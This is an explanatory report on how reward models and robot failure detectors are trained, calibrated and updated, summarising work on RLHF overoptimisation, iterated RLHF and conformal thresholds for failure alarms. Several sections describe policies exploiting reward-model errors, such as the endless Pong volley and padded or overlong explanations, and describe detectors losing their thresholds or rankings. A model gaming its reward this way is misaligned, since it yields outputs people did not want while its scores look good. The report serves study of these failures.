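# Updating reward models and robot failure detectors: effects on behaviour and on the reliability of their signals

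## What are reward models and failure detectors, and what does it mean to update them?

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores the output of another model, most often a language model, by how highly people are likely to rate it. A failure detector is a model that scores a robot's attempt at a task, while the attempt is under way, by how likely it is to fail. Developers train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores higher, and they connect the failure detector's score to an alarm so that the robot can stop or a person can take over. In both fields, the model that writes the answers or chooses the robot's actions is called the policy.

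Reward models and failure detectors both learn to score from examples collected from a particular policy at a particular time. Afterwards, the policy is trained further, the robot moves to a different table with different lighting, and people's views of what makes a good answer change. Developers then update the scoring model, which can mean anything from retraining it from scratch to adjusting a single number. The effect of an update depends on how the model produces its score.

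### A reward model learns from comparisons

Nobody can write down a formula for a good plain-language explanation of a hospital letter, but a person who reads two explanations of the same letter can usually say which is better. So developers building an assistant to explain these letters have the language model write two answers to each prompt, ask people to pick the better one, and train the reward model on their choices.

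The standard bridge from picks to scores is the Bradley-Terry model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, write it in this form:

P(y0 preferred to y1) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(y1) − R(y0)))

Here y0 and y1 are two answers to one prompt and R is the reward model's score. Suppose the scores are 2 for y0 and 1 for y1. The exponent is then −1, and exp(−1) is about 0.37, so the formula gives a probability of 1/1.37, or about 73%, that a person picks y0. Equal scores give 50%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Training adjusts the reward model's weights to make the picks that people made more probable. The penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability of the actual pick, which in this example is 0.31 if the person chose y0 and 1.31 if the person chose y1.

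The formula depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 10 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged. A score of 7 therefore has no meaning on its own, and a 7 from last month's reward model may not indicate the same quality as a 7 from the retrained model.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the step that uses these scores to change the policy. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well. In the version that Wolf and colleagues describe, the quantity to maximise is the reward minus a penalty for drifting away from the starting point:

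total reward = R(x, y) − β · log( π(y | x) / π_start(y | x) )

The prompt is x, the answer is y, and π(y | x) is the probability that the policy being trained gives to that answer. The starting policy's probability for the same answer is π_start(y | x), and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from the starting policy. If training has made an answer 20 times as probable, the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is about 3, and a β of 0.1 lowers the answer's reward by 0.3 points. The average of this logarithm over the answers that the policy now writes is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved, in units called nats.

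The penalty is there because the reward model learned from the starting policy's answers, so its scores rely more on extrapolation as the policy moves further from them. Researchers choose the penalty's strength, β. Wolf and colleagues set it to 0.0001 unless they say otherwise. At that value, even 100 nats of drift lowers the reward by only 0.01 points, so the reward model determines nearly all of how the policy changes in their experiments.

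Their experiments also replace human judges with a model of 7 billion parameters, which supplies the preferences that reward models of 70 or 160 million parameters learn from. Researchers call such a stand-in a gold reward model. They can use it to measure "true" quality as often as they like, but they are measuring agreement with the larger model, and people may disagree with that model too.

### A failure detector learns from runs

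*SAFE* (2025) introduces a robot failure detector of the same name. In one of the paper's thirteen real-robot tasks, an arm has to "place the green block on the yellow block." The policy that controls the arm is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. Each recorded run of the policy, from the first movement to success or failure, is called a rollout.

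The VLA computes long lists of numbers, called internal features, as it turns images into movements. SAFE takes the features from the last layer, just before they become actions, and passes them through a small network of one or two layers that outputs a risk score. In one version, each step of the run produces a number between 0 and 1, and the score is the sum of these numbers so far. This score never falls, and it rises quickly while the features resemble those of failed runs but hardly at all otherwise. Another version uses a recurrent network, which carries a memory from step to step. Its score stays between 0 and 1 and can fall again after rising.

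SAFE learns from rollouts that are each labelled only as a success or a failure. Training raises the failure score at every step of a failed rollout and lowers it at every step of a successful one. This is crude, since the early part of a failed rollout may have gone well, but it makes labelling easy because nobody has to mark when the failure happened.

A threshold turns the score into an alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) uses the simplest rule, which keeps the threshold fixed during a run and triggers the alarm once the running maximum, the highest score so far, exceeds it. Whether a run triggers the alarm therefore depends only on its highest score. If five successive scores are 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3, the running maximum is 0.2, 0.3, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.6. With a threshold of 0.5, the alarm starts at the third score and stays on when the scores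 fall.

Researchers usually grade a detector by whole runs as well. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, counts a failing run as detected if the detector raises an alarm at any step, and a successful run as correctly passed only if it raises none. The detection rate is the share of failing runs with an alarm, and the false-alarm rate is the share of successful runs with an alarm. Successful runs of long tasks are more likely to count as false alarms, because a detector that checks its score a hundred times in a run has a hundred chances to raise one.

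### Detectors that never see a failure

SAFE needs failed rollouts, but Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* that a comprehensive set of failures is slow and expensive to collect, and that a classifier trained on some kinds of failure may miss others. In their example, one policy failed in several ways at the simple task of putting a square on a peg: the square slipped out of the gripper early or late, landed tilted upward, tilted downward or slightly tilted, or never left the table.

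Their detector, FAIL-Detect, learns only from successful runs. It can use several risk scores, but they favour one based on a network that maps observations from successful runs onto random noise with a known, bell-shaped distribution. An unfamiliar observation tends to land far from the centre of that distribution, and its squared distance from the centre is the risk score. The detector flags a failure when the score exceeds a threshold computed from successful runs.

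A good policy may cope with something unfamiliar, such as a block of an unusual size, but a detector that reacts to novelty alone will raise an alarm anyway. FIPER, the detector that Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) present in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, therefore raises an alarm only when it detects two signs at once.

One sign is unfamiliarity, which FIPER measures with two networks. The first has random weights that never change, and the second is trained to copy the first one's output on observations from successful runs. The two outputs are close on familiar observations and differ more on strange ones. The other sign is uncertainty about what to do next. FIPER samples a batch of action plans for the same moment and computes their entropy, a measure of how thinly the plans spread over the possibilities. In one of the paper's tests, an arm stacks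 three blocks in any of six arrangements, so a policy that has mastered the task may still produce very different plans for one scene. Variance would be misleading here because it rises with the distance between plans, whereas entropy stays low if the samples are concentrated on a few distinct plans.

FIPER adds up each score over a short window of recent steps and raises an alarm only if both sums pass their thresholds. With one type of threshold, Römer and colleagues found that this rule caught 72% of failing runs and gave false alarms on 16% of successful ones. Raising an alarm when either sum passed caught 98% of failing runs but gave false alarms on 82% of successful ones, which would make the detector close to useless on a robot that mostly succeeds.

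### How successful runs set a threshold

All of these detectors set their thresholds using conformal prediction, a family of methods that use past runs to bound the error rate on new runs of the same kind. *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling* (Huang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest version, called split conformal prediction because the runs that set the threshold are separate from those that trained the score. The method takes the peak score from each of n successful runs and sorts these peaks from lowest to highest. For a tolerable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the peak whose rank is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

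With 19 runs and α = 0.05, the rank is 20 × 0.95 = 19, so the threshold is the highest of the 19 peaks. If a new successful run comes from the same conditions as the old ones, its peak is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order, so it exceeds the threshold one time in 20.

At α = 0.1, nine runs are enough, since 10 × 0.9 = 9 again picks out the highest peak. Five runs are too few, because 6 × 0.9 = 5.4 rounds up to 6 and there is no sixth peak. Using the highest of five peaks as the threshold only limits the false-alarm rate to one in six, about 17%. With n runs, α can be no smaller than 1/(n + 1). Jadhav and colleagues faced this limit on real robots, where they had five calibration runs per stream. They set a target false-alarm rate of 50% there, and they don't report the actual rate for the real runs.

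SAFE and FAIL-Detect use a more elaborate variant, as does *FailureSpot* (2026), which is designed to find when a failure begins. Because scores normally rise and fall during a task, this variant produces a band that changes over the run instead of a single number. It still requires new successful runs to be exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that only chance determines their order. A distribution shift, which is a difference between the data used to develop a model and the data it now receives, removes the guarantee. In SAFE's own tests, for example, false alarms exceeded the chosen rate on three of five benchmarks when thresholds set on familiar tasks were applied to new ones.

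The guarantee also doesn't limit missed failures, so an alarm that never goes off would satisfy it. Römer and colleagues note that FIPER's bound covers only successful runs, because a bound on missed failures would require failure data.

### Ranking and calibration

Ranking and calibration are separate qualities of a score. A score ranks runs well if failing runs tend to score higher than successful ones. The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen failing run has a higher peak score than a randomly chosen successful run, and guessing gives 0.5. Calibration is good when the alarm goes off on only as many successful runs as the operator agreed to accept. Six invented runs show the difference.

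| Run | Outcome | Peak score | Alarm at threshold 0.40 | Alarm at threshold 0.60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | success | 0.20 | no | no |
| B | success | 0.35 | no | no |
| C | failure | 0.45 | yes | no |
| D | success | 0.55 | yes | no |
| E | failure | 0.70 | yes | yes |
| F | failure | 0.90 | yes | yes |

At a threshold of 0.40, the detector catches all three failures and gives one false alarm. At 0.60, it gives no false alarms but misses the failure in run C. Neither threshold change affects how the runs are ranked. The failed run has the higher score in eight of the nine possible pairs of one failure and one success, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89, at any threshold. Because the successful run D scores higher than the failed run C, the detector can catch every failure without a false alarm only if the scores themselves change.

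This report distinguishes two kinds of update. Recalibration changes the threshold, or the mapping from score to probability, without changing how the scores rank the inputs. Refitting changes some or all of the model's weights and can make that ranking better or worse.

AUROC needs careful interpretation in robotics because a failing robot often continues until time runs out. On one set of simulated tasks, Jadhav and colleagues found that a detector using only elapsed time would flag every failure with a false-alarm rate of about 10%. When they counted each run only up to the length of the task's shortest recorded run, that detector's AUROC fell to exactly 0.5. *SAFE* shortens runs in a similar way in one of its simulated benchmarks. Its better version averages an AUROC of 0.78 in simulation on tasks absent from its training. On the real arm, no method in the comparison exceeded 0.64 on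 new tasks, so a detector's ranking may be rather weak even before anything has drifted.

The same distinction applies to reward models. Tripling all the scores in the earlier example gives the two answers 6 and 3 instead of 2 and 1. The order is unchanged, but the predicted chance that a person picks the better answer rises from 73% to 95%. If people pick it 73% of the time, the tripled scores are badly overconfident. Recalibrating a reward model is also riskier than recalibrating an alarm, because it can change the best policy. Tripling the reward without changing the KL penalty has the same effect on that policy as cutting β to a third, so the policy will move further from its starting point even though the reward model still ranks every pair of answers the same way.

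### What an update can change

An update can reach into a scoring model at several depths, and it may combine more than one of these changes.

- The training data. When Wolf and colleagues repeat the RLHF cycle (iterated RLHF), they collect new preferences on the latest policy's answers. They can then train on the new comparisons alone, on all the comparisons so far, or on a sample from every round.
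- All the weights. Wolf and colleagues start each new reward model from the same base model, with a fresh output layer, so nothing learned in earlier rounds survives in that model except through the data. A detector can likewise start afresh on recent runs, or its whole network can go on learning.
- The last layer only. The detector of Jadhav and colleagues has a network that boils each moment of a run down to 130 numbers, and the score is a weighted sum of them. After every run the update recomputes the 130 weights from the outcomes so far, with a pull towards their original values, and the rest of the network stays as it was.
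- The threshold only. Developers can compute it again from a new batch of successful runs, or let it move a little as results come in.

Changing only the last layer can reverse the ranking of two runs. Suppose the network reduces each run to two numbers, which are 0.2 and 0.8 for a failing run C and 0.8 and 0.2 for a successful run D. With weights of 0.8 and 0.2, C scores 0.32 and D scores 0.68. Swapping the weights swaps the scores. If the network computes the same numbers for two runs, however, the last layer cannot separate them, and doing so requires changing earlier layers.

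The new data for an update normally come from the policy being judged. The assistant writes the pairs of answers that people compare to train the next reward model, and the robot arm performs the runs whose outcomes train the next detector. The new data therefore include no comparisons of answers that the current policy never writes, and no examples of mistakes that the arm no longer makes. Detector research often avoids this problem by keeping the policy fixed. *SAFECAST* (2026), which builds on SAFE, freezes the policy while the detector is trained, calibrated and tested. This isn't possible with a reward model, because its purpose is to change the policy, and the changed policy then writes the examples used to train the next reward model.

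## Why do reward models and failure detectors become unreliable if they are left alone?

A scoring model that nobody updates keeps giving the same score to the same input, but it becomes unreliable when something around it changes. The policy can begin to produce outputs unlike those the scoring model learned from. The surroundings can change, as when someone moves a robot's camera or users start asking an assistant harder questions. The standard for judging outputs can also change, as when people come to prefer shorter answers or a warehouse starts counting a dented box as a failure.

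New surroundings and new standards come from outside the training process. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out that a language model tuned on a fixed set of example answers does not adapt to changing user preferences unless someone retrains it. A reward model fitted to a fixed set of comparisons has the same limitation. Changes in the policy, however, are the purpose of RLHF, so developers cannot prevent them by collecting a better first batch of data.

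### Training moves the policy away from the data

After training, a policy often writes answers that it rarely wrote at the start. When the KL divergence of the trained policy from the starting policy is 10 nats, the trained policy's answers are typically exp(10), or about 22,000, times as probable as they were at the start. Developers could collect 100,000 comparisons of the starting policy's answers without including any answers like the trained policy's, and collecting more would mostly add answers similar to those they already had.

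Training also selects for answers that the reward model overrates. If ten answers are equally good and the reward model's scores for them are off by random amounts, the highest score goes to the answer that the model overrates most. Reinforcement learning repeats this selection at every step, so a reward model can be accurate on average for the starting policy's answers and still be badly wrong about the ones that training favours.

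Christiano, Leike and colleagues ran into the problem in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), when they trained policies to play Atari games and control simulated robots. A person compared pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the policy's behaviour, and a reward model learned from the choices. Three processes ran at the same time: the policy acted and learned from the predicted rewards, the system sent pairs of clips to the person, and the reward model kept training on all the comparisons so far.

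Christiano and colleagues also tried using only comparisons from the beginning of training, to test whether the continuing comparisons mattered, and the results were poor. In Pong, a video game based on table tennis, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and it repeated the same volley endlessly. They attribute this to changes in the mix of situations the policy met, which meant that the reward model captured only part of the true reward.

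This could happen because a beginner at Pong misses most balls and rarely wins a point, so early clips contain plenty of evidence that missing is bad but very little about winning. More clips of the same beginner would have the same gap, however carefully people compared them.

### The overoptimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models, where it is harder to spot than endless volleys in Pong. They trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on pairs of answers labelled by a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against each reward model, which stayed fixed, and tracked the gold model's score. That score at first rose along with the reward model's score, but later fell while the reward model's score kept rising.

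They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other, best-of-n sampling, leaves the policy's weights alone: the policy writes n answers and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, these formulas fitted the gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

R is the gold score, set to zero for the starting policy. The coefficient α determines how fast the score rises at first, and β determines how strongly overoptimisation reduces it.

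With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25 for best-of-n, the gold score is 0.75 at d = 1, peaks at 1 when d = 2, and falls back to 0.75 at d = 3. Best-of-n has a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes when the reward model picks from about 150 answers. Picking from 22,000 answers would give a result no better than picking from six. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, then found that it still fit when they tested it on up to 60,000.

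In reinforcement learning, the gold score peaks where log d = α/β − 1, so a modest change in β moves the peak a long way. With α = 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL divergence of about 7 nats to about 20. Larger reward models did better mainly because β was smaller, while α barely changed. Reinforcement learning also needs far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so the two methods' distances aren't comparable.

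Simple random error cannot explain the fall. Gao and colleagues work through a case in which the reward model's score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed. For each extra point of reward-model score, the expected gold score rises by

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the two variances are equal, each extra point adds half a point of real quality, so quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Quality can decline only if the errors break these assumptions, for example by growing as the policy moves away from the reward model's data.

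In experiments with a 12-million-parameter reward model, more initial comparison data led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. But the researchers found no clear rule linking α and β to the amount of data, a gap that *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also points out. A developer therefore can't use their results to work out how many comparisons would keep the peak beyond a given distance.

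A KL penalty also did not make the reward model more reliable far from its training data. In their experiments, it acted like early stopping, with the policy following the same curve but stopping sooner. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

Later work found the same pattern in direct alignment algorithms, which train the policy straight from the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measures quality by how often GPT-4 prefers the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. The problem presumably persists because the policy is still learning from a fixed set of comparisons.

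### A fixed reward that stayed calibrated

A fixed reward can stay reliable as the policy changes. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested one on mathematics problems. Their judge, a model of about 26 billion parameters, takes a problem and an answer and outputs the probability that the final answer is correct. They average its output over two orders of the options and adjust it with two parameters fitted on 1,024 labelled answers from four other models. They then froze the judge and used its probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller language model, for 100 steps.

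The researchers graded every answer the policy wrote during training against an answer key, but did not use these grades in the reward. This let them check the reward on 25,600 answers as the policy changed. They measured calibration error by sorting the answers into ten groups by predicted probability and averaging the gap between the predicted and actual share of correct answers in each group. The error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for a judge that used the same underlying model but took its probabilities from next-word prediction.

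The average reward stayed 4 to 6 percentage points below the policy's true accuracy throughout, so there was no sign that the policy was exploiting the judge. The policy's accuracy on a separate test rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% from training on the answer key.

The comparison judge undervalued the policy's answers by more, 9 to 13 percentage points, but it didn't break down during training either. The policy trained on it reached 75.5%, and the difference from 76.8% may be noise. If neither frozen judge broke down despite their difference in quality, the task is probably part of the reason.

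Whether a final answer in mathematics is correct doesn't depend on who wrote it or how long it is, so a judge that can work out the answer can apply the same test to any policy. The policy also has few ways to raise its score without being right. But people's preferences between two explanations of a hospital letter may depend on tone, length and detail, and a policy can exaggerate any of these.

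Agnihotri and Kapoor also report that the judge did worse where it couldn't easily check the answer, which fits this account. Before calibration, 87% of the mathematics answers that it scored above 0.9 were correct, compared with 76% for graduate-level science questions and 74% for computer code, which it read without running.

The judge is also less well calibrated on harder problems. When the researchers trained the policy only on problems that it mostly failed, the judge gave the policy's answers an average 28% probability of being correct, but only 17% were. It still ranked correct answers above wrong ones well, with an AUROC of 0.89, so the harder problems had affected its probabilities more than its ranking. The researchers propose refitting the two calibration parameters on about a hundred labelled hard answers. They haven't tried this on the hard problems, but the same refitting lowered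 the calibration error on code from 0.142 to 0.090.

This is good evidence that a fixed reward can stay reliable when the policy changes somewhat, but the case is narrow. The researchers did one training run per reward, on mathematics only, with a judge about 15 times the size of the policy, and they were testing their own company's model. They didn't train a policy against an ordinary reward model fitted to preferences, the kind that overoptimisation studies examine.

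### How a detector loses its threshold, its ranking or both

A failure detector usually monitors a policy without training it, so training doesn't push the robot towards the detector's mistakes. The detector becomes less reliable mainly when the surroundings change or developers replace the policy. Replacing the policy can lower the ranking of a detector fitted on the old one. The table below changes the peak scores of the six invented runs used earlier to show what can happen, with the alarm threshold kept at 0.40.

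| Situation | Successful runs | Failing runs | False alarms | Failures caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.70, 0.90 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Threshold lost | 0.50, 0.65, 0.80 | 0.70, 0.85, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.89 |
| Ranking lost | 0.20, 0.35, 0.55 | 0.15, 0.30, 0.70 | 1 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 0.44 |
| Both lost | 0.55, 0.70, 0.80 | 0.50, 0.75, 0.95 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 0.56 |

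Recalibration is enough if the only problem is that the threshold no longer fits the scores. In this case, the scores have risen but kept their order, so a new threshold of 0.67 restores the old performance exactly.

A lost ranking is harder to notice. Successful runs score as they did before, so the false-alarm rate looks normal and a conformal bound on false alarms still holds, but the detector now misses two of the three failures. Catching all three would require a threshold below 0.15, which would also trigger the alarm on every successful run. Developers have to refit the detector and then recalibrate it, because refitting changes the scores that the old threshold was based on. Losing both qualities requires the same two steps.

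*SAFECAST* tested the two repairs separately. It ran VLAs under ordinary conditions and then again with changes such as a distracting object on the table or a reworded instruction. It used the extra runs to retrain SAFE's small network, reset its thresholds, or both, and then tested the detectors on runs with further changes. In simulation, each VLA did 2,406 test runs. One VLA, π0, completed 64% of its runs, and another, OpenVLA, completed 29%. On a real arm, the tests included new objects, new tasks, clutter and different lighting.

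The results below are F1 scores, averaged over target false-alarm rates from 10% to 90%. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures the detector catches, and a perfect detector scores 1.

| Detector | π0, simulated | OpenVLA, simulated | π0, real arm | π0-FAST, real arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alarm on every run | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| SAFE without the extra runs | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
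| New thresholds only | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Retrained network only | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.81 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.54 | 0.81 |

Retraining the network helped more than resetting the thresholds in all four cases, by a wide margin for π0 on the real arm. This suggests that misplaced thresholds were only part of the problem. Even after these repairs, an alarm that went off on every run would have had a higher F1 score than any of the detectors for π0 on the real arm. Adding more kinds of variation to the extra runs, such as coloured tabletops and instructions in the passive voice, generally gave worse results than using only distracting objects and paraphrases.

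The study can't show how much the changed conditions reduced reliability, because it doesn't test the same detector before and after the change or list false-alarm rates. It does report an area under a curve of detections against false alarms, but a detector that raises an alarm on every run scores 0 on that measure, whereas its AUROC would be 0.5. Resetting the thresholds raised this area from 0.33 to 0.44 for π0 in simulation, although the network's scores didn't change, so the measure partly depends on where the thresholds are set.

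Mahato and Ren (2026) come closer to a before-and-after test of ranking in *Early Warning Signals for OpenVLA Failure under Visual Distribution Shift*. They kept OpenVLA fixed and altered only the camera images in five simulated tasks. Covering part of the image with a black rectangle cut OpenVLA's success rate from 57% to 17%. They fitted a weighted sum of OpenVLA's internal features to recognise the steps shortly before a failure, using data from runs with the rectangle.

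On failed runs with the rectangle, this detector's AUROC was 0.972. On failed runs where the image was shifted instead, to imitate camera jitter, the unchanged detector's AUROC was 0.689. These AUROCs measure how well the detector distinguishes steps within 15 steps of a failure from other steps in failed runs, so they aren't comparable with AUROCs for whole runs.

The drop probably overstates how much the new disturbance harmed detection. The fitting and test runs shared the same tasks, starting positions and random seed, which may have inflated the first figure in particular. The researchers acknowledge that even the 0.689 may partly come from a cue such as how far the task has progressed. They also altered the colours, but the policy never failed under that change, so there were no failures to detect.

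Frequent warnings were a problem even without a disturbance. Mahato and Ren set the threshold at the 95th percentile of the step scores on unaltered images, and their best detector still started an average of 3.32 separate warnings per episode. Warnings were active for only 2.63% of the steps, but a few brief warnings are enough to interrupt a run repeatedly. Some may have been justified, since OpenVLA failed 43 of 100 runs with unaltered images in the main comparison. The warnings were counted on the same runs used to set the threshold, so the count doesn't show how camera jitter affected false alarms.

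## Does retraining the reward model on new preferences stop the policy from exploiting it?

Retraining the reward model reduces exploitation but doesn't end it. In Gao, Schulman and Hilton's overoptimisation experiments, the reward model stayed fixed while the policy moved away from the answers used to train the reward model. Iterated RLHF narrows this gap by collecting comparisons of the current policy's answers and retraining the reward model on them. But developers then train the policy on the new reward model, and the policy moves away from those answers too.

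### One round of the loop

For the assistant that explains hospital letters, one round of iterated RLHF has seven steps.

1. The current policy writes two explanations of each letter.
2. People, or a gold reward model standing in for them, pick the better explanation in each pair.
3. Developers choose which comparisons to train on: only the new ones, all of them so far, or a sample from every round.
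4. They train a new reward model on those comparisons.
5. They decide whether to use its scores alone or to combine it with earlier reward models.
6. They choose where the policy starts: from the original policy, the latest one, or a mixture.
7. They train the policy to raise the score, and the resulting policy writes the explanations for the next round.

Suppose the longer explanation was usually the better one in the first round. The first reward model then gives longer explanations higher scores, and the policy learns to write explanations that are far too long. In the second round, people compare pairs of these and mostly pick the shorter one, so the second reward model stops rewarding extra length. But it will have other faults, which may only show once a policy has trained on it. Each reward model learns from comparisons of the previous policy's answers, but the policy then trained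 on it writes different ones.

### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Wolf and colleagues ran this loop for four rounds with a 410-million-parameter policy. In each round, the gold reward model compared pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions from AlpacaFarm, a public dataset for testing RLHF methods. The researchers then trained the policy for 6,000 steps, and every 300 steps they scored its answers to 2,000 instructions it hadn't trained on. They used eight random seeds for all but one configuration. The remaining configuration, which had four seeds, used only the latest comparisons and the latest reward model and restarted the policy from its original version.

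With all the comparisons pooled and the policy restarted each round, the gap between the reward model's score and the gold score narrowed from round to round. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero when the policy moved more than about 200 nats from its starting point. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance. For most methods, the gains became small after three rounds.

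Some overoptimisation remained after the fourth round in every configuration, and average scores understated it. Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of the reward model's and the gold model's scores, after putting both on the same scale. The distributions became more alike as the policy's answers approached those in the reward model's training data, but diverged again as the policy moved further. This happened in every round, and fastest in the first.

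More rounds of retraining are also not guaranteed to remove the problem. Wolf and colleagues relate the loop to performative prediction, the study of models whose use changes the data they later receive. A reward model is stable in this sense if developers can train a policy on it, retrain the reward model on that policy's answers, and get the same reward model back. Repeated retraining has been proven to converge to such a model if, among other conditions, a small change in the model causes only a small change in the data. Reinforcement learning generally breaks that condition, because a slightly different reward can produce a very different policy.

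### Pooling old and new comparisons

Of the three choices in the loop, the choice of training data had the clearest effect on the reward model. Pooling all comparisons so far gave the highest gold scores, especially between 50 and 200 nats from the starting policy. Using only the latest comparisons, or a sample of the same total size drawn from every round, still prevented the collapse seen in the first round.

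These results suggest that newer comparisons and more comparisons both help. The reward model trained only on the fourth round's comparisons had as many as the first reward model, so its advantage over the first can't come from quantity. It likely did better because its comparisons cover the kind of answers that a trained policy writes. Pooling provides four times as many comparisons by the fourth round, which probably explains most of its further advantage. The mixture of old and new answers seems to matter less, because an equal-sized sample from all four rounds did only slightly better than the fourth round's comparisons alone.

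Wolf and colleagues also link the advantage of pooling to having more comparisons, citing Gao, Schulman and Hilton's finding that this reduces overoptimisation. They tested whether it mattered that random sampling could pick one instruction several times and miss others. Including each instruction exactly once helped slightly between 100 and 250 nats.

The cost of training on the pool grows in proportion to the number of rounds. Pooling also assumes that the old preferences still hold.

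### Combining successive reward models

To preserve what earlier reward models had learned, Wolf and colleagues kept them and tried averaging the scores of all the models so far, taking the lowest of those scores, and averaging the models' weights to make a single model. If three reward models score an answer 5, 4 and 1, the average is 3.3 and the lowest is 1. Using the lowest score therefore gives little reward to an answer that exploits a fault in only one model.

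With reward models of 70 million parameters, neither kind of averaging clearly beat using the latest model alone. At 160 million, averaging the scores and taking the lowest score improved the most, and both approached the results of pooling by the fourth round. These two methods require running every past reward model on every answer during training, so they move the extra computation of pooling to a later step. Averaging the weights avoids this because it leaves only one model to run.

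### Why a better reward model doesn't undo what the policy has learned

Restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable choice. When training continued from the latest policy, the policy overoptimised again in the second round, and its average gold score didn't rise above zero in the third or fourth. The reward models in these runs were trained on samples from every round. With the same kind of data, results improved over the rounds when the policy restarted each time.

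The researchers also tried starting from a mixture of the policy's weights before and after the previous round of training:

start of round k = (1 − η) × start of round k − 1 + η × end of round k − 1

With η = 0.5, the policy starts halfway between the two, and with η = 1 it continues from where it left off. The mixture improved steadily on average and worked better with the larger reward model, but it couldn't recover the seeds that had overoptimised badly.

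A new reward model can't directly reverse a habit, because the habit is stored in the policy's weights. The reward model affects those weights only by scoring the answers the policy writes during further training. Each answer's effect depends on how its score compares with the training algorithm's expected score for that prompt. If every answer has the same fault, penalising it doesn't favour one answer over another.

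Suppose the policy has learned to open every explanation with an empty paragraph of reassurance. The old reward model added a point for this paragraph, and the new one subtracts a point.

| Explanation | Old score | Old score minus average | New score | New score minus average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | +0.5 | 1.0 | +0.5 |
| B | 2.6 | +0.1 | 0.6 | +0.1 |
| C | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |
| D | 2.2 | −0.3 | 0.2 | −0.3 |

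Once the expected score has adjusted to the new reward model, training favours the same explanations as before. The correction takes effect only when the policy writes an explanation without the paragraph. If it does so once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 256 has about a 2.5% chance of containing such an explanation. If the original policy left the paragraph out half the time, the first batch after restarting from it would contain about 128.

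Wolf and colleagues similarly attribute the failure to recover to long training, which had reduced the policy's entropy and left its answers less varied. The KL penalty can also make recovery harder if developers measure it from the latest policy, because it then penalises a return to earlier behaviour. In these experiments the penalty was probably too weak to matter.

Restarting the policy each round discards useful learning along with the learned exploits, so the policy has to relearn the same things every time. Continuing from the latest policy would be safer if each round stopped before the gold score fell, but outside an experiment there is no gold score to monitor.

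### A new reward model may use a different scale

Developers also have to check whether the new scores mean the same as the old ones. The Bradley-Terry formula fixes only the differences between scores, and in practice the size of those differences depends partly on how long the reward model trains and how consistent its labels are.

Some experiments with gold models always label the answer with the higher gold score as the winner. With labels this consistent, widening the gap between the reward model's scores for a correctly ordered pair always lowers the training penalty, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.13 at 2 and 0.02 at 4. Longer training can therefore spread the scores out without changing their order.

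A wider spread of reward scores weakens the KL penalty relative to the reward. Suppose β is 0.1. Policy A has an average score of 1.0 and a KL divergence of 2 nats, so its total is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. Policy B has an average score of 1.5 and a KL divergence of 10 nats, so its total is 1.5 − 1.0 = 0.5, and training favours A. If a retrained reward model doubles every score, the totals become 2.0 − 0.2 = 1.8 for A and 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0 for B. Training now favours B, whose KL divergence is five times as large, although the reward model ranks every answer as before. Developers would have to double β to 0.2 to restore the original balance between reward and penalty.

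The effect on individual answers can be large. The policy that maximises the reward minus the penalty follows this formula:

best π(y | x) is proportional to π_start(y | x) × exp(R(x, y) / β)

Suppose the starting policy writes two answers equally often, their scores differ by 1, and β is 0.5. The best policy then writes the higher-scoring answer exp(2), or about 7.4, times as often as the other, which is 88% of the time if these are the only two answers. Doubling the score gap raises the ratio to exp(4), or about 55, and the share to 98%. If the reward model scores the worse answer higher, the policy now writes that answer almost every time.

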